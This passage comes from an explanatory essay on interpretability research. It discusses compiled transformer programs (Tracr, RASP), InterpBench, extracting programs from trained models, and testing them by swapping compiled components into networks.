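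The compression experiments use a shared matrix W, which forces every variable to keep the same direction in all layers. This assumption looks more realistic now than it did in 2023. Shone and Dunlap tested it by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them.

### Bringing programs and trained models closer

Researchers have tried to close the gap between compiled models and trained language models from both sides. InterpBench starts from the compiled side by training transformers to follow compiled programs. But the tasks are still small algorithms, and the training doesn't determine how a component encodes its variable.

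Another option is to train a language model to run a RASP algorithm in addition to modeling language. This would be closer to the case of an ordinary language model, because the algorithm's variables would have to coexist with everything else the model represents. An experimenter could measure how much the variables' directions overlap with the model's other directions, and whether the overlap grows as more programs are added. However, a training method that encourages a separate subspace for the program may also prevent this overlap.

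Other researchers look for programs in trained transformers. Lindner and colleagues mention 2023 work by Friedman and colleagues, who built on Tracr to learn transformer programs from data instead of writing them by hand. More recently, researchers have tried to extract RASP-like programs from transformers after ordinary training. A program extracted this way would list the variables that the network had learned. The list could serve the same purpose as the compiler's labels if changing each variable in the network had the effect that the program implies.

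The sorting task shows why this last condition is needed. An extracted program that merely gave the right outputs could have described either the two-layer method or the letter counting that the trained transformer apparently used.

As a further check, Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing part of a trained network with a compiled component. They cite work on modular addition in which researchers swapped in their own idealised version of a network's calculation and the network's performance improved. In a language model, the compiled part would have to read its inputs from the model's crowded stream and write its results along directions that later layers use. This would work only if the experimenter had identified those directions correctly and allowed for the interference between them.
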